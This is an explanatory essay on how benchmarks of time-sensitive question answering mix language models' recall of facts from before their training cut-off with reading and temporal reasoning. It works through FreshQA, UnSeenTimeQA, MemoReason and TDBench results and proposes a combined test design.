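Checking every answer on the same schedule would waste work on stable facts and miss changes in volatile ones. If an answer changes about once every T years and someone checks it every R years, it will be out of date roughly R / 2T of the time, as long as R is much shorter than T. For a footballer who changes clubs every three years, a check every six months leaves the answer wrong about 8% of the time. The twelve classes in RecencyQA, by Piryani and colleagues, could help set the interval for each question. Questions such as who leads the Olympic medal table would need checks timed to the event.

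Automatic checking reduces the work of reviewing an answer key but can add errors to a good one. Suppose 4% of the answers have changed since the last review and a program gets 10% of its answers wrong, about the error rate in Jiang and colleagues' web check. Replacing every gold answer with the program's answer would then introduce more errors than it fixed. It is safer to have the program flag differences and a person decide which answer is correct. Ahmed and colleagues keep each version of their benchmark fixed and plan to record changes in later versions, so that researchers can reproduce old scores.

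The third remedy is to accept any answer that was correct at a date the model states. This is fairer to models with older knowledge. Without the date requirement, an outdated answer such as "China" would always be marked correct.

*Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) uses DyKnow, a benchmark that marks answers as correct, outdated or incorrect, to show why marking should take dates into account. Human markers agreed with only 67% of the answers that DyKnow marked correct. Agreement rose to 98% when models also had to say when the fact began and the marking took that date into account. Such a check could catch a model that correctly names Donald Trump as the current US president but dates his term from 2017, because its information is from his first term.

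This kind of marking needs a full history of each answer. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* builds such histories from Wikidata for heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners. An answer that matches a former holder of the post is outdated, but one that matches nobody isn't necessarily invented, because Wikidata may have left someone out or the program may not have recognised another form of the name.

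## Why does mixing facts from before and after the cut-off hide what is measured?

The total score on a mixed benchmark averages a model's scores on facts from before and after its cut-off, and these two scores depend on different abilities. The model may be able to recall an older fact, but it has to find a newer one in a text, work it out or guess. Many combinations of the two scores give the same total.

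### The total as a weighted average

Let w be the share of questions about facts from before the cut-off. The total score S is then:

S = w × (score on facts before the cut-off) + (1 − w) × (score on facts after it)

In April 2023, GPT-4 without search scored 26.9% on FreshQA's valid-premise questions under Strict marking. Vu and colleagues also split these questions at the start of 2022, a few months after GPT-4's declared cut-off. GPT-4 scored 58.2% on the older knowledge and 8.1% on the newer. Putting these figures into the formula gives w:

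26.9 = 58.2w + 8.1(1 − w)

w = (26.9 − 8.1) / (58.2 − 8.1) ≈ 0.375

That means 141 of the 376 valid-premise questions were older and 235 were newer. GPT-4 got 82 of the older questions and 19 of the newer ones right.

A version of GPT-4 with a cut-off in April 2023 and no other change would score 58.2% overall if it did as well on the newer questions as on the older ones. That is more than double the original score, with no gain in reasoning. Under Relaxed marking, the total would also double, from 39.6% to 80.9%.

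Real scores have risen by similar amounts. *UnSeenTimeQA* compared two GPT-4 versions, and the one with the later cut-off answered about 2.5 times as many FreshQA questions correctly, although the versions may also have differed in other ways.

The value of w depends on the model as well as the benchmark. It is 0.375 for the original GPT-4 but would be close to 1 for the imaginary version, so their total scores would average different mixes of old and new facts. Changing the questions also changes w. If three-quarters of the questions had been about older knowledge, the original GPT-4 would have scored about 45.7% without any change to the model.

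### Would a later cut-off really double the score?

The thought experiment assumes that the newer questions would be as easy as the older ones once the facts were in the training data. They probably wouldn't be, because a larger share of the older questions have answers that never change. Amazon's founder is the same in every text that names him, while the answer for Brad Pitt's most recent film depends on when the text was written. A later cut-off adds the newest answer to the training data without removing the old ones.

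GPT-4's low score on newer knowledge could come from the cut-off, from the kind of question or from both. Of its 101 correct answers, 82 were about older knowledge and 81 were to never-changing questions, but Vu and colleagues don't report how these groups overlap. GPT-4 also refused to answer 60% of the fast-changing questions, compared with 16% for ChatGPT, and newer training data might not change how often it refuses.

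A model can have learned a new fact and still give the old one. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on Vietnam's July 2025 reform, which cut the number of provinces from 63 to 34. At least 20 of the models had learned about the reform. But when a question about an old address gave no date, 14 of those 20 named the new province alone in at most 11% of answers. Adding a date after the reform raised that share, to as much as 100% for some models. A model's score on facts from before its cut-off therefore depends on which date it assumes as well as on what it has learned.

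A later cut-off would raise GPT-4's overall score even if the newer questions remained harder than the older ones. If it closed only half the gap, GPT-4 would score about 33.2% on newer knowledge and 42.5% overall. Its total would rise by more than half, again with no gain in reasoning.

### What if all the facts are old?

A tester could avoid the mixture by using only facts from before the cut-off, as TimeQA now does for any current model. That makes w equal to 1, but the model can then combine recall with reading.

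*UnSeenTimeQA* reports that GPT-4 answered 44% of a sample of easy TimeQA questions without the Wikipedia page and 74% with it. How many could it have answered by reading alone, if it had remembered nothing? Suppose that it never loses a recalled answer when it gets the page, and that its memory never spoils a correct reading. The 74% then consists of every question it could answer by recall, by reading or by both. The limits follow in three steps:

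1. **Minimum.** Recall accounts for 44 of the 74 points. The other 30 must come from reading, so reading alone would give at least 30%.
2. **Maximum.** The page might also have been enough for every question that the model could recall. Reading alone would then give 30 + 44 = 74%.
3. **If recall and reading are independent.** Reading then works equally often whether or not the model can recall the answer. GPT-4 couldn't recall 56% of the answers, and the page gave it 30 of those 56 points. Reading alone would therefore give 30 / 56, or about 54%.

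The same pair of scores therefore fits a poor reader with a useful memory and a good reader whose memory added nothing.

The 54% estimate is probably too low, because a fact that many texts state clearly is easier to recall, and the Wikipedia page may well state it clearly too. If GPT-4 could have found 80% of the recalled answers on the page, reading alone would have given 0.8 × 44 + 30, or about 65%.

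For a sample of hard TimeQA questions, the scores were 39% and 71%, which gives a range of 32% to 71%. This is almost the same range as for the easy questions, so we can't tell from these scores whether GPT-4 was worse at reading for the hard ones. Each sample had only 150 questions, so each score also has a margin of error of seven or eight points.

The assumption that models still give the answers they recall when they can search is also doubtful. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six models on difficult web-search questions after removing every document that supported the right answer. On average, the models solved 26.1% of the questions without any tools but only 6.2% when they searched the remaining documents. (A question counted as solved if any of four attempts was right.) Pham and colleagues found a much smaller loss on Seal-Hard, where GPT-4.1-mini's score fell from 13.8% to 11.8% when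 it used its built-in search.

TimeQA's pages usually contain the answer, so they should cause a model to lose fewer of the answers it can recall. If GPT-4 did lose 10 points' worth of recalled answers when given the page, reading would have to account for 40 of the 74 points, which would raise the minimum to 40%. The 30% is therefore a safe lower limit, apart from lucky guesses. The upper limit is less safe, because a model that answers from a false memory instead of the page will score below its true reading ability.

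Even an exact measure of how well a model reads wouldn't isolate temporal reasoning, because a model can answer many easy TimeQA questions by matching words. A closed-book test of old facts doesn't isolate it either, as the frequent answers in TempLAMA showed.

### What if all the facts are new?

Using only facts from after the cut-off makes w equal to 0 and removes most direct recall, but a model can still get points without reasoning about time.

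The simplest way for a model to answer a question about the period after its cut-off correctly is to repeat an old answer that still holds. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) measured how much this helps on 322 SituatedQA questions. Between 2018 and 2021, the answer changed for 157 of them and stayed the same for 165. A T5 model trained on the 2018 answers scored 36.0% exact match against those answers and 17.4% against the 2021 ones.

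Nearly all of that 17.4% could come from persistence, meaning that old answers stay true. If T5 had done equally well on both groups of questions and then lost every point where the answer had changed, it would have scored 36.0 × 165 / 322, or about 18.4%. Its real score was slightly lower, so it is not evidence that T5 could work out what had happened since 2018.

A model can also get credit for an old answer when a past winner wins again, as *Succession* did at the Emmys. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) is designed to prevent this by keeping a fact only if the answer changed after the model's cut-off and the new answer differs from the old one. Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami would qualify for a model with a 2022 cut-off, but a player who left his club and then returned to it would not. But a test with only changed facts can't show whether a model wrongly abandons answers that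 are still true. Phan and Nguyen compare ten earlier resources and find that only EvolvingQA and evolveQA include unchanged facts and also count outdated answers separately.

Models can also score points on multiple-choice questions by guessing. *Are LLMs Prescient?* tested GPT-3.5, which had a cut-off of September 2021, on questions about later news. With four options, it scored 44.4% for 2022, 41.5% for 2023 and 43.1% for 2024, far above the 25% expected from blind guessing. It scored only about 50% for 2020 and 2021, so it kept most of its score after the cut-off. One likely reason is that a language model wrote the wrong options, and some may have been implausible.

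Some of the news questions also had old answers, such as how many US states the total solar eclipse of April 2024 would cross.

Scores can also be too low for unrelated reasons. On true-or-false questions from 2024, the model Mixtral-8x7B scored 36.0%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. It often refused to answer, and the researchers counted refusals as wrong.

A model that can search may find the answer stated outright. For *UnSeenTimeQA*, three people checked questions from TimeQA, TempReason and MenatQA and found the answers to between 88% and 98.8% of them through Google, reading at most five articles per question. These were old facts, but the name of a new champion is often just as easy to find. Finding it is a useful skill, but it may not involve comparing dates.

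A search may even turn up the test's own answers. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in six medical benchmarks. In one, a search agent found pages containing both the question and its answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. The researchers estimate that such leaks raised total scores by up to 4%. Medical exam questions circulate widely online, so the effect may be smaller for time-sensitive benchmarks, but FreshQA's answers are public too.

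### Two models with the same total

An invented benchmark has equal numbers of questions about facts from before and after the cut-off. Each question comes with an article that contains the answer. Two invented models, A and B, have the same cut-off, but A remembers a lot and reads badly, while B remembers little and reads fairly well. For both models, recall and reading are independent. The table gives percentages.

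| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Older answers it can recall | 80 | 8 |
| Answers it can find by reading | 20 | 50 |
| Score on older facts | 84 | 54 |
| Score on newer facts | 20 | 50 |
| **Total** | **52** | **52** |

On the older facts, A recalls 80% of the answers and finds a fifth of the remaining 20% by reading, which gives 84%. B recalls 8% and finds half of the remaining 92%, which gives 54%. On the newer facts, neither model can recall anything, so each model's score is the share of answers it finds by reading, which is 20% for A and 50% for B.

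If both makers moved their models' cut-offs past every fact in the benchmark, A would score 84% and B 54%. A would appear to have improved by 32 points and B by two, although neither had become better at reading. If the benchmark's maintainers instead replaced all the questions with newer ones, A would score 20% and B 50%. A modest change in the mix can also change which model scores higher. A leads by 58.4% to 52.4% when 60% of the facts are older, but B leads by 51.6% to 45.6% when 40% are.

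*LiveBrowseComp* describes a real pair of models much like this one. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, MiniMax M2.5 solved 73.0% with search tools and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 69.8%. Without tools, MiniMax solved 44.5% and DeepSeek 20.4%. Search therefore added 28.5 points for MiniMax and 49.4 for DeepSeek.

The gap in added points exaggerates the difference in search skill, because MiniMax had fewer points left to gain. MiniMax gained 28.5 of a possible 55.5 points (51%), while DeepSeek gained 49.4 of 79.6 (62%). DeepSeek is still ahead on this measure, though its total score is lower. As with TimeQA, these percentages estimate search skill only if search skill is independent of recall.

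The researchers then wrote 335 new questions that depended on facts from the previous 90 days and avoided widely reported events. Every model they tested scored below 2% without tools. With search, the models scored roughly 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about the same effort for both sets. Much of the models' apparent search skill on BrowseComp had probably depended on memory.

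### When is the total the right number?

One reply is that users care about overall accuracy, not how the model reached each answer. Someone who asks a chatbot which team Messi plays for wants the right name, whether the model remembered it, read it or guessed it. FreshQA suits this view because its questions are meant to resemble real searches.

The total score is enough for someone choosing between finished products to use now. A tester can run both products on the same day against an up-to-date answer key and choose the one with more correct answers, as long as the benchmark's mix of questions resembles the user's own. Separating recall from reasoning would add nothing to that decision. The total is also a reasonable way to check whether an update has made a product more useful, even if newer training data accounts for the whole gain.

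Which system scores higher overall can depend on the mix of questions. FreshQA has equal numbers of its four question types by design, rather than in proportion to how often users ask them. In the 2023 test, Google Search alone scored 48.9% on valid-premise questions, slightly more than the 47.1% for GPT-4 with Self-Ask, a method that splits a question into simpler ones and looks each one up. But Google scored 55.6% on one-hop questions and 32.4% on multi-hop ones, while GPT-4 with Self-Ask scored 43.7% and 55.6%. If half of a user's questions were one-hop and half multi-hop, Google would get 44.0% right and GPT-4 with Self-Ask 49.7%.

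A total score also doesn't show how confident a model was in its wrong answers, which may matter to users. Zhang and Choi set a confidence threshold above which T5's answers were 55% accurate in 2018. Against the 2021 answers, accuracy above that threshold was only 27.2%. When they set the model's confidence to zero wherever the correct answer had changed, this accuracy rose to 47.8%. The total score stayed at 17.4%, because the model's answers were the same, but a user who saw only the confident answers would have received far fewer wrong ones. No real system can identify exactly which facts have changed, so this is the best case, but it shows that two systems with the same total score can differ greatly in usefulness.

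The total score is a poor guide to what a developer should fix. Models A and B both score 52%, but A needs to get better at reading, while B would gain more from better recall of older facts. A researcher also can't use the total to claim that one model reasons about time better than another.

The total can also mislead a buyer who plans to keep the same model for a year. As facts change, a smaller share of the buyer's questions will concern facts from before the model's cut-off. If that share fell from half to a quarter, model A's score would drop from 52% to 36%, while model B's would drop only to 51%.

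## How can recall and reasoning be told apart?

A model can't recall a fact that is new, altered or invented. New facts soon enter the training data of later models, so researchers have also edited real pages and made up facts. Other researchers check whether a model gets the dates right as well as the answer.

### Changing the page

The researchers behind *UnSeenTimeQA* tested whether GPT-4 uses the page that comes with a question. They drew 150 questions from each part of TimeQA, TempReason and MenatQA and asked them under four conditions:

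1. No page. GPT-4 sees only the question, such as "Where did Leo Messi play in 2010?"
2. True page. It also gets the Wikipedia text, which has the answer, FC Barcelona.
3. New answer. The text has "FC Aftermath" in place of FC Barcelona, and FC Aftermath becomes the gold answer.
4. New answer and new name. The text and the question are now about "Teo Tsiuri", and the gold answer is still FC Aftermath.

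The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | No page | True page | New answer | New answer and name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeQA, easy | 44 | 74 | 52 | 46 |
| TimeQA, hard | 39 | 71 | 56 | 37 |
| TempReason, level 2 | 40 | 66 | 28 | 32 |
| TempReason, level 3 | 35 | 69 | 40 | 37 |
| MenatQA, scope | 39 | 80 | 53 | 41 |
| MenatQA, order | 35 | 75 | 57 | 43 |
| MenatQA, counterfactual | 33 | 54 | – | – |

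The counterfactual questions have no altered versions because their pages don't contain the gold answers.

The first and last columns measure different abilities, although their scores are close. Without a page, GPT-4 can only remember or guess. With the new answer and name, memory is no help, because nothing GPT-4 learned about Messi could lead it to "FC Aftermath". Nearly all of the 46% on easy TimeQA questions must therefore come from reading, and its closeness to the 44% scored without a page is a coincidence. The researchers conclude from the similar scores that GPT-4 answers from memorised facts instead of reasoning about time, but the comparison doesn't support that conclusion.

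Together, the two figures almost account for the score with the true page. If recall and reading were independent, GPT-4 would miss 56% × 54% of the easy TimeQA questions and get about 70% right, close to its actual 74%. In the other five rows with altered pages, the same calculation gives 59% to 64%, while the actual scores were 66% to 80%. Memory clearly helped, but GPT-4 also seems to have read the altered pages less well than the true ones.

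One possible reason is conflict with known facts. When the page lists Messi at FC Aftermath, GPT-4 may answer "Barcelona" from memory, which is true but counts as wrong. Renaming him should remove most of the conflict and raise scores in the last column. Instead, scores fell in five of the six rows, by up to 19 points, and the one rise, from 28% to 32%, is within sampling error. Conflict can't be the main cause unless the renaming itself lowered scores.

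The edits may well have left some articles inconsistent, because the program replaced only exact matches of a name. If an article introduces "Lionel Messi" and then calls him "Messi", the edited version could seem to be about two people. "Barcelona" could also remain where the program was looking for "FC Barcelona". The researchers checked some pages by hand and call such cases negligible, but they give no count.

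The replacements may also have been implausible, because they were random names of the right general kind. "FC Aftermath" looks odd in an article that still describes Barcelona's stadium and players, and a careful reader might suspect a mistake in the page.

Another problem is that nobody checked whether TempReason's pages contain the answers. If a page doesn't contain the original answer, a program can't replace it, so the new gold answer won't be on the page either. That could explain why TempReason has the two lowest scores in the "new answer" column.

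The wrong answers would help to choose between these explanations, but the published results count only the correct ones. If GPT-4 often answered "FC Barcelona" when the page had FC Aftermath, it was relying on memory. If it named some other club from the page, it had misread the page.

### Invented facts

UnSeenTimeQA then introduces a benchmark of the same name with no real facts in it. Its scenarios come from a logistics problem used in planning competitions, in which trucks and airplanes carry packages between cities. A program works out a valid series of 25 to 33 events, gives each event a random duration and tracks every package, so it can generate both the questions and the answers.

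One scenario includes these events at an airport:

- 9:06 to 9:46: package 5 goes onto the airplane.
- 9:51 to 10:50: package 2 goes on.
- 10:56 to 11:19: package 0 goes on.
- 11:24 to 12:09: the airplane flies to another city.

The question is where package 2 will be at 11:42 if loading package 5 is delayed by 40 minutes. Under the rules, a delay pushes back all later events by the same amount. Package 2 now finishes loading at 11:30 and the airplane leaves at 12:04, so at 11:42 package 2 is on the airplane, which is still at the airport. Either the airplane or the airport counts as correct in the answer key.

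A model that ignored the delay in this question would still answer "the airplane" and be marked correct, because package 2 would be in flight on the same airplane at 11:42 even without the delay. Another published example asks where a package is two hours before 3:50 PM, but the package is on the same airplane at both times, so a model could ignore "two hours before" and still be right. If many questions are like these, the scores are too high.

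The benchmark has 10,800 questions at four levels. Easy scenarios give the start and end of each event, and medium ones give the start and the duration. Hard scenarios give only durations, so the model has to add them up. At the "serial" hard level, events happen one after another, and at the "parallel" hard level, some happen at the same time. A third of the questions at each level ask about a stated time, a third about a time such as "2 hours after 8:13 PM", and a third about a delay.

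| | Easy | Medium | Hard, serial | Hard, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.7 | 92.9 | 49.8 | 42.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92.6 | 89.9 | 38.4 | 39.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 66.9 | 63.7 | 15.1 | 13.7 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 93.3 | 84.4 |

The human scores come from three people who answered only 15 questions per level, but the models' scores drop far more than theirs. GPT-4o can work out an end time from a start and a duration almost perfectly, but it gets only about half of the questions right when it has to track time across a long chain of events.

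The researchers read 60 of GPT-4o's wrong answers to hard questions. In the serial version, 60% of the errors began when the model left out a relevant event. In the parallel version, 70% began when it treated simultaneous events as consecutive. None of these errors involves memory of the world, which is the design's main advantage. Testers can also generate new scenarios if a later model has trained on the published ones.

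These models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do much better. *CogniLoad* (2025) uses invented logic puzzles of adjustable length that aren't about dates. DeepSeek-R1 solved 97% of the puzzles with 20 statements, 87% of those with 50, and 27% of those with 250. UnSeenTimeQA's scenarios are near the short end of that range, so it would need longer scenarios to challenge a current model.

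Strict rules for formatting answers can also lower scores on synthetic tests. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) reports results for several models on Test of Time, another synthetic benchmark. Open models did rather poorly on some parts, which the paper attributes partly to the benchmark's formatting rules.

### Do package puzzles test the same skill as biographies?

The skills needed for UnSeenTimeQA and for questions about biographies overlap only in part. UnSeenTimeQA gives the time or duration of every event, keeps all events within about a day, and includes only questions that have an answer. In a biography, the reader has to find the dates, notice that "the next Olympic game" means 2016, and infer that a player left one club when he joined another. Comparing the dates afterwards is often easier. Once the facts were in a standard list, the program by Dai and colleagues used fixed rules, without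 a language model, to answer 91% of TempReason's level 3 questions.

Training experiments also suggest that skill on one temporal benchmark may not carry over to another. Test of Time and the multiple-choice benchmark TRAM each have one part on date arithmetic and one on the order and relations of events. Abbood and colleagues trained six small models on one part at a time. The models improved by 7 to 23 points on that part, but their scores on the matching part of the other benchmark changed by between −3.2 and +1.1 points.

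Bazaga and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on TimeQA greatly improved performance on TempReason. They presented both datasets as lists of dated facts, so a shared format may explain the difference. In Abbood and colleagues' study, training on TRAM's arithmetic questions raised scores on its other questions by 11 points, largely because the models had learned to answer in the required format.

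This evidence is limited because the six models had at most 12 billion parameters and neither study compared package puzzles with biographies. A narrow gain from training also doesn't prove that two tests measure unrelated abilities. Still, a model that scores 94% on package puzzles may not be able to work out from an article who held an office in 1987.

*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) uses a language model to write fictional entries in Wikidata's format, including events that result from other fictional events. Questions based on these entries resemble those in TimeQA and TempReason much more than questions based on invented facts about packages do.

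### Real documents and their fictitious twins

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) edits real documents far more carefully than the altered-page test does. It uses 100 short texts on well-known subjects, mostly Wikipedia introductions, with 12 questions for each. Every text has ten fictitious versions with new people, places, organisations, numbers and dates. The sentences are otherwise unchanged, as is the logic of the questions.

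Rules keep each version coherent. If a text reports fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must still add up. Events stay in the same order, lifespans stay realistic, and every mention of a person changes together. The researchers searched the web to make sure that the invented names didn't already exist. A language model drafted the annotations and 15 people corrected them, which took about 200 hours. Almost half of the questions and answers needed changes, so automatic editing alone would have left many errors.

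In one fictitious text, "Velanthor" is liberated in 1938 and the "Sovereign Pact Stability Council" is formed in 1949. When asked how many years passed between the two events, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answered 9. OLMo-3-7B-Think, a related model that reasons before it answers, correctly answered 11.

The next table shows the accuracy of all nine models on the real and fictitious texts. "Change on time questions" covers only the questions about dates, ages and durations whose answers differ between the versions. For reasoning questions on fictitious texts, the last column shows the share of wrong answers that repeated the answer from the real text.

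| Model | Real texts | Fictitious texts | Change on time questions | Errors that repeat the real answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7 | 92.3 | −6.7 | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7 | 90.3 | −7.4 | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8 | 88.8 | −4.4 | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.8 | 87.7 | −4.8 | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.1 | 86.3 | −2.6 | 2.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 87.3 | 85.9 | −4.6 | 1.1% |
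| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.9 | 75.6 | −15.6 | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.3 | 76.9 | −4.1 | 3.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 69.3 | 66.4 | −3.7 | 2.5% |

Every model did worse on the fictitious texts, but most lost only about three points overall. The drops on time questions are larger but less certain, because each is based on 100 questions. Five of the nine drops are statistically significant.

When the models failed, they almost never gave the real-world answer. Even when four of the models saw texts with the real names but new dates and numbers, only 2% to 3% of their errors repeated the real-world answer. Familiar facts therefore seem to make a text easier to work with, but the models weren't simply reciting what they knew. The researchers don't know how familiarity helps. For OLMo-3-7B-Think, they found no clear link between how often a text's names appear in the training data and how much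 the model's accuracy dropped.

These results cast doubt on the size of the drop in the altered-page test. GPT-4 lost 28 to 39 points in that test when both the answer and the name changed, while the largest drop on MemoReason's time questions was under 16. GPT-4's age probably doesn't explain the difference, since Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, lost only about four points.

Mixing real and invented facts doesn't explain it either. Tighidet and colleagues tested models on texts in which they had replaced only some of the facts, as in the altered pages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91.9% with 80% of the facts replaced and 92.3% with all replaced. Each of the other models also had less than a point between its score on its worst mixture and its score on the fully fictitious texts.

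Careless editing is a more likely cause, but the two studies also differ in other ways. MemoReason uses short texts and instructs the model to use only the document. TimeQA's articles are long, and GPT-4 may have answered from memory when it couldn't find the answer in the text. Altering the page would make such questions much harder, even if the editing were perfect.

MemoReason has no closed-book condition, so it doesn't show how many of the real answers each model already knew. A small gap between scores on the real and fictitious texts also doesn't mean that a model reasons well, since a model that got everything wrong would have no gap. Llama-3.1-8B lost only 1.4 points overall but came seventh of nine on the fictitious texts.

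### Checking the dates as well as the answer

Some tests keep the real facts and ask the model for more than a name. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, introduces TDBench, which also marks the dates in a model's explanation. It builds each question from a database table whose rows have start and end dates, such as a list of national leaders:

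1. The program looks for a rule about what can be true at one time. For example, a country has only one president at a time, so the country, the role and a date together determine a name.
2. It adds a condition on the dates, using 13 possible relations between two periods. One period may end before the other begins, contain it or overlap it, for instance.
3. It runs the query on the database to get the answer and the dates that the answer depends on.
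4. GPT-4o turns the query into an English question.

One question asks which Brazilian president's term ended exactly four months before 1 May 2019. The answer is Michel Temer, and the model must also state that his term ended on 1 January 2019. A language model checks the dates in the response.

The researchers asked eight models closed-book questions about who or what is current. The table shows some of the results for facts from Wikipedia.

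| Model | Correct answer | Correct answer and dates | Correct answers with wrong dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.9% | 48.8% | 34% |
| Gemma2-27B | 69.3% | 32.8% | 53% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 64.6% | 56.7% | 12% |
| Average of all eight | 56.9% | 35.2% | 38% |

The researchers report the average difference as 21.7% of all responses, which is 38% of the correct answers (21.7 / 56.9). For laws, carbon taxes and heritage sites, about half of the correct answers came with wrong dates. Scoring the dates as well moves Llama3.1-70B ahead of GPT-4o in the ranking.

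A correct name with a wrong date suggests that the model recalled the name rather than working it out from the dates. But a model can know who is king of Sweden now without knowing when he came to the throne, so a wrong date here is a gap in knowledge more than a failure of reasoning. A correct date doesn't prove that the model reasoned, since it can recall dates as well as names. The model's explanation also may not reflect how it reached its answer.

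The date check is more informative when the prompt contains the relevant database rows. On open-book questions with a single correct answer, GPT-4o named the right person or thing 67.8% of the time, but got both the name and the dates right only 43.7% of the time. The prompt contained the dates, so a failure of recall can't explain the gap. Grading errors may explain part of it, because the language model that checks the dates is right only about 91% of the time.

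TDBench also includes questions with no answer, which can expose a model that only matches dates. In one, the model is asked which US president's term ended exactly half a year before 20 January 2001. No president's term ended then, but one wrong answer was Bill Clinton, whose term ended on 20 January 2001. GPT-4o correctly handled 62.4% of the questions with no answer, and Mixtral-8x7B 7.8%.

### One set of questions, three conditions

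These designs work better together. The altered-page test used the same questions throughout, but its editing was rough and almost all of its facts were old. MemoReason's editing was careful, but it left out the closed-book test and didn't separate facts by date. A tester could combine their strengths as follows:

1. Collect time-situated questions about people's careers, each with an article that somebody has checked for the answer.
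2. Sort the questions by when the fact became public, and leave a margin around the model's cut-off. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the older group could end in September 2025, just before its financial knowledge starts to fade, and the newer group could begin in October 2026, a few months after its declared cut-off.
3. Make a fictitious version of each article and question, following rules like MemoReason's.
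4. Ask every question closed-book, with the true page and with the fictitious page.
5. Keep the wrong answers, and note which of them are outdated or repeat the real answer.

The two groups should have a similar mix of relations and similar article lengths. Otherwise, a difference between them could come from the questions instead of the cut-off.

Suppose a model gets these results, which are invented:

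| Condition | Older facts | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 45% | 4% |
| True page | 82% | 66% |
| Fictitious page | 63% | 61% |

The closed-book row shows how much the model can recall. It also tests the margin, because a high score on the newer facts would mean some had leaked into training or were easy to guess.

On the older facts, the model scores 19 points higher with the true page than with the fictitious one. Not all of that has to come from recalling answers, since the fictitious pages may be harder to read for other reasons. The newer facts provide a check. The model can't recall those answers, but it still does five points better with the true page. If the fictitious pages are equally awkward in both groups, recall accounts for about 14 of the 19 points:

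(82 − 63) − (66 − 61) = 14

The correction could be wrong if old knowledge interferes with the model's use of new facts. A model that knows only a player's former club may give that club even when the page names the new one, which would lower its score with the true page. The tester should therefore count outdated answers.

The fictitious-page scores, 61% and 63%, are the best measure of what the model can do without recalling the answer, but they combine reading with temporal reasoning. To separate the two, the tester can replace the fictitious article with a list of its dated facts, as ReasonQA does with real facts. If the model's score on the older group then rose from 63% to 88%, trouble finding the facts and dates in the article would account for about 25 of the 37 points lost. The other 12 would come mainly from choosing the wrong entry on the list.

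Asking each question with several dates from the same period, as Chen and colleagues did with TimeQA, would show whether the model uses the whole period or answers correctly for one year by chance.

Such a test needs many questions because the 14-point estimate combines four scores, each with its own sampling error. With 150 questions in each group, the margin of error would be about 15 points, too large to show that recall had helped at all. With 1,000 in each group, it would be about six points. Collecting 1,000 newer facts takes time when the model is only a few months old, and adding more older questions can't make up for a shortage of newer ones.
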